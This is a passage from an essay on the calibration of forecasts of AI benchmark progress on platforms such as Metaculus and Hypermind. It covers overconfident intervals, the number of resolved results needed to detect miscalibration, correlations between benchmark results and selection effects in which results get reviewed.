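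MMLU's rise in 2022 was less dramatic. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) lists scores of 60.0% for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 and 67.5% for Chinchilla the following March. With Gopher alone, the crowd's forecast would have been only 0.12 units too low. The miss therefore required two successful general-purpose models in one forecasting period, which a forecaster should have considered quite possible.

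Forecasters may also stay too close to the current record, especially when no new results appear for a while. Some of the clearest examples come from forecasts that Open Philanthropy (2023), a philanthropic funder, commissioned from Metaculus and later analysed. For the June 2021 record on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the middle half of the crowd's forecast ran from 57.3 to 57.6. A new paper raised the record to 58.7. Moving the interval up by 1.1 points would have covered that result, but widening it without moving its centre would have taken more than five times the width. On PASCAL-Context, a test of labelling every part of an image, the middle half was less than a tenth of a point wide, and the result was 1.5 points above it. A middle half should miss half the time, but these forecasts left almost no room for the improvement an ordinary new paper could bring.

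A Hypermind participant suspected that the current score displayed beside each question had this effect. The 2023 forecasts suggest that the display wasn't the only cause. In July 2022, the crowd expected a gain of 0.57 units on MATH and only 0.24 on MMLU, although forecasters would have seen the current score for both. They seem to have expected scores on each benchmark to keep rising at roughly their earlier pace. The actual gains were 0.82 on MATH and 1.12 on MMLU, so MMLU gained more even though it had been improving more slowly.

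Forecasts that were never updated would lower the crowd's central estimate and, if the crowd's distributions were pooled, widen the combined forecast. They could therefore explain part of the 2023 MMLU miss, but probably not an upper tail that was too short. Most of the crowd had certainly updated its MATH forecast, since the central estimate for June 2023 rose from 21% to 64.1%. Most of the same people probably updated their MMLU forecasts too, though they had less reason to because MMLU had surprised them less.

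A new benchmark offers few earlier results to extrapolate from, and its first gains are often large. In one example from Steinhardt, the record rose from 67% to 86% within two months, then took four more months to pass 90%. Progress also slowed in log-odds, from a gain of 1.1 units to one of 0.4, so the ceiling doesn't fully explain the slowdown. MATH, which was a few months old when the contest opened, fits this pattern, but new benchmarks don't always call for high forecasts. RE-Bench was new when the 2025 survey opened, and the median forecast was almost exactly right. Newness makes large errors more likely in general, which is a reason for wider intervals.

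Forecasters have sometimes overestimated scores on benchmarks that were near their ceiling. The record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, was 90.94% in June 2021 and had not changed by February 2023. The Metaculus crowd had forecast 91.9% for that date, with a middle half of 91.4% to 92.5%. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, the record stayed at 87.8% over the same period, while the crowd's middle half was 90.5% to 92.7%. Researchers may have run out of room for improvement or lost interest in the tests. The survey's overestimate for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 may have a similar cause.

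The last possible cause is inexperience with extreme percentiles. Steinhardt thinks novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be, and he credited his own practice for his longer upper tail on MATH in 2024. His median was nearly the same as the tournament experts', but his 95th percentile was 43% farther above the median than theirs, measured in log-odds. The result fell inside the experts' range, so this case doesn't show that they needed a wider one.

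Experienced forecasters can also make their intervals too narrow. Lifland was ninth on Metaculus's overall leaderboard in 2022 when he found that his tails on numerical questions were too short. But nearly all of his most confident yes-or-no forecasts were correct, which suggests that skill at judging whether an event will happen doesn't automatically carry over to forecasting a distribution.

Metaculus forecasts were often overconfident too. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that only 2 of 16 numerical questions resolved inside the middle 50% of the crowd's forecast distribution, when about 8 should have. Low central estimates alone would explain this only if the results were typically about 1.8 standard deviations above them. But Open Philanthropy summarises the analysis as finding weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred,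 so narrow intervals are the more plausible explanation. However, the questions covered different kinds of quantities, and both hits concerned the number of papers on a topic, which is probably easier to extrapolate than a benchmark record.

### Finding overconfidence before the results arrive

A large set of forecasts can reveal overconfidence before any question resolves. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked visitors to his website about 30 questions about AI. Visitors gave the probability of an event for half of the questions and a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer for the other half. Carlini offered to email them a reminder of their predictions every January from 2026 to 2030. He had noticed that many people were very confident about AI's future, and he believed they would have been just as confident, and completely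 wrong, five years earlier.

If two readers give ranges that don't overlap, at least one of them will miss. Suppose every reader is 90% sure of their range, but 40% give ranges that end below 50 and another 40% give ranges that start above 50. Then at most 60% of the ranges can contain the answer. On one question, this might only mean that some readers had misleading information. If it happened on most of the range questions, average coverage would be well below 90% whatever AI systems went on to do.

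This check can detect only disagreement. If every reader had given a range of 7% to 20% for MATH in June 2022, the check would have found no problem, even though every range missed the result. When forecasters do disagree, it can't show whether the high or the low ones are wrong. It could have revealed overconfidence among people whose forecasts differed, but not the shared low expectations behind the MATH forecast.

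After discussing his readers' forecasts early in 2025, Carlini made his own case for wide intervals in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025). He wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they plateaued. He had dismissed language models as toys even after PaLM came out in 2022, and later models had passed every limit he might have set for them. To show that progress can also stall, he compared AI with the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years, then halved over the next five and never recovered. Someone extrapolating that growth in the mid-1960s would have expected a base on the moon.

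His argument supports long tails in both directions over several years. It is weaker for a benchmark record one year ahead, because the record can't fall below its current level.

### Wider intervals or higher ones?

A fair test of a correction uses only what forecasters could have known at the time. The four Hypermind errors from June 2022 average +0.58 units, so a forecaster might have raised every later central estimate by that much. Another might have kept the central estimates and set the interval width from the root mean square of those errors, which is 1.0 unit. If errors follow a bell curve, this gives 80% intervals extending about 1.3 units on either side of the central estimate. The table applies both corrections to the six later forecasts.

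| Forecast | Original centre | Raised centre | Widened 80% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH, 2023 | 64.1% | 76% | 33% to 87% | 69.6% |
| Hypermind, MMLU, 2023 | 72.5% | 83% | 42% to 90% | 86.4% |
| Survey, SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 88% | 93% | 67% to 96% | 80.9% |
| Survey, Cybench, 2025 | 62% | 74% | 31% to 85% | 82% |
| Survey, OSWorld, 2025 | 60% | 73% | 29% to 84% | 72.6% |
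| Survey, FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 54% | 16% to 71% | 40.7% |

Raising the central estimates would have reduced the average error for 2023 from 0.56 units to 0.32, with all of the improvement coming from MMLU. It would have left the average error for 2025 at 0.54. The OSWorld forecast would have been almost perfect and the Cybench forecast much better, but the SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath forecasts would have been much worse. Some forecasters, including three of the AI Futures Project's staff, had already forecast too high on some benchmarks. A general upward shift would also have made the SQuAD and WikiSQL forecasts worse.

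Whether forecasters expected too much or too little progress has also depended on the field. Planned Obsolescence describes a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. Game-playing and robotics progressed more slowly than the experts expected, and language use progressed faster.

The widened intervals contain all six results, but several are more than 50 points wide. Their width also depends almost entirely on the 2022 error for MATH. A forecaster who dismissed Minerva's MATH result as a fluke and used only the other three errors from 2022 would have set 80% intervals extending less than 0.4 units each way, and only two of the six results would have fallen inside them.

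Much of the extra width on the low side is wasted. At the time of the 2023 forecasts, the records were already 50.3% on MATH and 67.5% on MMLU. Cutting the intervals off at those scores would have removed 17 points from the MATH interval and 25 from the MMLU interval without excluding either result. The intervals would then extend farther above their centres than below them, with the centres unchanged.

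Lifland suggests getting a long tail another way, by adding a very wide component with a small weight to a forecast. This allows for possibilities that the forecaster hasn't thought of. It barely moves the median, so the FrontierMath forecast would have stayed accurate, and the component could have given Minerva's score a meaningful probability. It makes the forecast somewhat less sharp in years without surprises. It also can't correct a central estimate that is far too low, and forecasters who do raise their central estimates may not raise them enough. After the MATH miss, Lifland moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, but AI systems reached that level in 2025.

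Cotra's 2026 interval of 15 to 40 hours will miss if the time horizon record ends the year at 46 hours, as in one extrapolation from METR's figures. Multiplying the whole interval by 1.15 would cover that value, and so would making it 27% wider on a logarithmic scale. Neither remedy would have fixed the miss on FrontierMath, where Todd's central estimate of 32% was 3.5 log-odds units below the 94% record. Raising the estimate by 0.58 units would have brought it only to 46%, and an interval extending 1.3 units each way from 32% would have ended at 63%.

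## Are there enough resolved forecasts to tell poor calibration from bad luck?

Too few benchmark forecasts have resolved for a firm answer. The largest set, from a tournament on Metaculus, contains 32 benchmark results. They suggest that the crowd's intervals were too narrow and that it underestimated progress over periods of several months, but not over almost two years.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 1% chance of missing with two 90% intervals in a row if the misses are independent, and a 10% chance if the two intervals always miss together. In general, the chance is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between the misses, so a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%. Hypermind's crowd missed on two benchmarks out of four in June 2022. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave four independent 90% intervals, two or more would miss about 5% of the time.

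### How many results would it take?

Suppose a forecaster publishes 80% intervals that really contain only 60% of results. A standard formula gives the number of independent results a reader needs to notice:

n = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

Here p₀ is the nominal level and p₁ is the true coverage. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of judging a calibrated forecaster miscalibrated, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a miscalibrated one. For a nominal level of 80% and true coverage of 60%, (1.96 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.20 = 5.98, which squared gives about 36 results. A calibrated forecaster's intervals would contain 28.8 of those 36 results on average, and rarely fewer than 24, while intervals with 60% coverage would contain 21.6 on average.

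| Nominal level | True coverage | Independent results needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 80% | 60% | 36 |
| 80% | 50% | 17 |
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 70% | 24 |

The Hypermind rounds of 2022 and 2023, the existential risk tournament and the survey for 2025 together produced 15 AI results. Even if all 15 were independent tests of one forecaster's 80% intervals, and those intervals contained the result only 60% of the time in the long run, a reader would have about a 40% chance of detecting the shortfall.

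Recording the percentile of the forecast at which each result falls can expose some errors with fewer results than counting hits and misses. If forecasts and results are normally distributed, a forecaster with the right spread but a centre one standard deviation too low gets 60% coverage from 80% intervals, and the results fall on average at the 76th percentile instead of the 50th. About nine independent results are enough to detect that shift from the average percentile, compared with 36 from coverage. But the average percentile can't reveal intervals that are correctly centred but too narrow, because the misses above and below cancel out.

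### One model can move several scores

Benchmark results are not independent because a new model or method usually raises several scores at once. GPT-4 set both June 2023 records, on MATH and MMLU. Claude Opus 4.5 set the Cybench record in the 2025 survey and contributed to the OSWorld record.

If every pair of results has the same correlation r, then n results carry as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, 36 results are equivalent to only 4.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than five. Adding more benchmarks from the same year therefore soon adds little, so a reader needs results from different years.

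Adding forecasters doesn't help much either. The 684 intervals in the 2025 survey were checked against only five results. A forecaster's errors also tend to go in the same direction on every benchmark. In a year of slow progress, the more optimistic respondents in Epoch AI's analysis would probably have forecast too high on most benchmarks.

Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* proposes giving related questions less weight as a rough remedy. A question counts as 1 the first time it appears, ½ the second time, ⅓ the third time, and so on. Metaculus admits the weights are partly subjective. It lists its tournament on AI progress among those whose questions are highly correlated by design.

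### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned that tournament in 2019. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*, it opened in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes and three rounds of about 30 questions each, covering the short, medium and long term. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) compared those results with the crowd's forecasts when each question closed. The benchmark questions closed between about four months and 22 months before their results.

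Prieto found each result's percentile in the crowd's forecast. Where a lower score was better, Prieto reversed the scale, so a high percentile always meant faster progress than expected. Prieto then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the percentiles were evenly spread. The test measures the largest gap between the share of results at or below each percentile and the share expected there. With 69 independent results, a gap of more than about 16 points would be significant at the 5% level. The largest gap was about 13 points, so the test found no evidence of bias.

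The picture changes when the questions are split by subject. This table is calculated from the percentiles that Prieto published with the analysis.

| Subject | Questions | Average percentile | Below the 80% interval | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 3 | 21 | 8 |
| Number of papers | 17 | 23 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Computing | 10 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Economic measures | 10 | 37 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
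| All | 69 | 44 | 14 | 47 | 8 |

The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of papers. These errors partly cancelled out in the pooled test. The 80% intervals contained only 68% of all results and 66% of the benchmark results. If the 32 benchmark results were independent, calibrated 80% intervals would contain that few of them only about 4% of the time.

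The two worst computing forecasts were both about graphics chip performance per dollar, and both missed for the same reason, a temporary rise in chip prices. Prieto attributed the rise to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Prieto also doubted that all the computing questions had much to do with AI, because several were about supercomputers that mostly run other kinds of calculation.

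### How much do 32 benchmark results show?

The 32 results come from only 13 tests and indices. The tournament asked about most of these for two or three of the dates June 2021, January 2022 and February 2023. In several cases the record didn't change between dates, so one score settled more than one question. The 90.94% record on SQuAD 2.0 settled three questions, falling at the 88th, 35th and 11th percentiles of their forecasts.

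The average percentile of 63 would be significantly above 50 if the 32 results were equivalent to at least 19 independent ones. Under Metaculus' rule for repeated questions, they are equivalent to about 21. But that rule, as applied here, ignores correlations between different tests, and many of these tests measured similar image-recognition skills, so the true number may well be below 19.

The errors also depended on the date. On average, results fell at the 77th percentile of the forecasts for June 2021, the 65th for January 2022 and the 47th for February 2023, so nearly all of the underestimate came from the shorter-term forecasts. This fits the crowd's habit of staying too close to the current record, since the forecasts for 2023 left more room for improvement. But it is weak evidence about later years, because all three dates came before GPT-4's release in March 2023.

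Three of the benchmark percentiles are recorded as zero, which can make a good forecast look bad. Two concern Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game that researchers use to test AI systems. The final score was the lowest one the question allowed, so no probability lay below it. But for January 2022, the crowd had put so much probability just above that score that its forecast did best of all 69 on Prieto's other measure, the log score. Without the three zeros, the averages for the three dates are 77, 73 and 58, so they still decline, but the crowd's forecasts look somewhat too low even in 2023.

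The log score compares the probability a forecast gave to the result with the probability an even spread over the question's range would have given it, and each point represents a doubling. The tournament's average was 0.70, or about 1.6 times the even spread, while the average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the even spread. On the benchmark questions the average was 0.79, but almost all of that came from four questions on which the record apparently did not change. On the other 28, the average was about 0.04, so the crowd barely beat the even spread.

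Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, objected in the comments that Prieto's comparisons were unfair. He pointed out that even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times out of three, because some sums are less likely than average. He added that many of these questions closed over a year before the result, which is unusual on Metaculus, so they should be harder than most. Prieto agreed that the second point was an important caveat.

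When asked how much of the pattern might be chance, Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then. Prieto expected the bias to shrink because forecasters had probably learned from their mistakes. Metaculus then opened a question on whether the bias would continue.

The way Metaculus combines forecasts may explain some of the misses. Prieto scored the platform's own aggregate, which gives more weight to people with good records and then increases the confidence of the result to correct for excessive caution. For the January 2022 record on One Billion Word, a test of predicting text, this aggregate had a very narrow peak near the current record, while the simpler community forecast was more spread out. Good coverage is harder to achieve if the platform narrows the intervals after people submit them.

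### Do the other reviews agree?

Before this tournament, Metaculus ran a smaller series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020. Prieto found no bias in the 34 that had resolved, and an average log score of 1.77 on the 11 with numerical answers. The forecasters included AI safety experts and some of Metaculus' best performers, but 11 results are too few to show whether that explains the score.

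*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) had pointed in the opposite direction from Prieto's benchmark findings. Across 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date, the median forecasts implied that 17 or 18 would happen, but 11 did. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasts would produce 11 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. That probability rises to 25% with the crowd's more sceptical 25th-percentile forecasts. Charles Dillon, who wrote the review, called the evidence weak, partly because progress in AI affects many questions at once. Half of the questions also had less than 77 days to run, and many were not about benchmark scores, so the crowd could have expected too many developments while expecting benchmark records to rise too slowly.

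The broadest review, by Metaculus (2023), covered 152 resolved AI questions. It scored forecasts on the 88 numerical questions by averaging their squared error over every possible threshold, so lower scores are better. The community forecast scored 0.096, while a forecast that spread probability evenly scored 0.172. The community forecast therefore contained useful information, but these scores don't establish that it was well calibrated. The aggregate that Prieto used scored slightly worse than the community forecast, at 0.103.

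The other 64 questions had yes-or-no answers. The community's average squared error on them was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Metaculus ran simulations that assumed all its probabilities were exactly right, and the error was higher than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of them. It concluded that it could neither claim perfect calibration nor rule out good calibration. Metaculus was defending its own record, but its conclusion fits the sample-size calculations.

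The reviews can't simply be added together. Metaculus included its AI progress tournament among the 152 questions, so many of the results that Prieto analysed appear in both reviews.

### Which results get counted?

More results wouldn't help if the surprising ones were more likely to be counted. Minerva's score on MATH prompted several articles and retrospectives, while few people have written about the result on Something Something v2, which fell inside the same crowd's interval. One aim of the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the existential risk tournament was to identify key surprises. If the institute picked the review's four AI results partly for that reason, the forecasts' true coverage may have been better than those four suggest.

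Luck can also affect which forecasters publish reviews of their results. Suppose 100 equally skilled, calibrated forecasters each publish five independent 80% intervals. About 33 of them will have no misses, and about six will have at least three. If only those six publish reviews, readers will wrongly conclude that forecasters are seriously overconfident, while if only the 33 do, forecasting will look easy. The AI Futures Project, for example, reported its staff's ranks in the 2025 survey only for the three who had chosen to share their names. They may have chosen before seeing the results, which would rule out selection by luck, but more confident forecasters may still have been more willing to be named.

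Questions about when something will happen can also mislead, because they stay open until the event happens, so early events are counted first. Of the 41 such questions in Dillon's review, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median date. Because of the counting order, this is not strong evidence that the crowd expected slow progress. Dillon therefore also checked the questions that hadn't resolved. The crowd had given five events at least a 75% chance of having happened by then, and only two had.

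New surveys tend to drop tests that researchers have abandoned or on which scores have reached the ceiling. The 2025 survey left out MATH and MMLU. This is sensible for a survey about the future of AI, but it removes the tests on which forecasts are most likely to be too high. The Metaculus tournament fixed its questions in advance and had to keep them. For February 2023, the results that ranked lowest against its forecasts were on SQuAD 2.0, WikiSQL and Montezuma's Revenge. Without those three tests, the average percentile would have been 63 instead of 47, and the crowd would have appeared to underestimate progress when it was about right on average.

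### A data set that could settle it

A convincing test would use perhaps a dozen varied benchmarks, chosen before anyone makes a forecast and kept until the end even if progress on some of them stops. The organizers would probably have to pay for test runs, since labs lose interest in old benchmarks and a missing score is hard to distinguish from a lack of progress.

Forecasters would need to submit full distributions, and the organizers would need to save them on a fixed date, long before the answer becomes clear. In its 2024 tournament comparing AI forecasting systems with people, Metaculus closed each question to the AI systems after 24 hours and scored only their last forecast.

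The organizers should also publish the scoring method before the first result. Metaculus warns that once results are known, people can usually find a method that supports the conclusion they prefer. In that 2024 tournament, giving related questions less weight moved one AI system from 18th place to 36th, even though it had answered over 100 questions. The choice of subjects to analyse also matters, because testing four independent groups of calibrated forecasts at the 5% level gives about a 19% chance that at least one will look biased.

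Such a test would need to run for several years. With 12 benchmarks a year, a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same year and none between years, each year provides as much information as 3.75 independent results. It would therefore take about ten years to tell 60% coverage from 80%. If the forecasts were full distributions, three years would be enough to detect that they were centred one standard deviation too low.

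The Metaculus tournament will soon provide a few more results. One of its long-term questions is what the record score will be on December 14, 2026, for miniImageNet, a test of recognising new kinds of object from a single example. The middle half of the crowd's forecast runs from 89.0% to 93.7%. The record was 86.1% in February 2023, when the crowd had expected about 90%.
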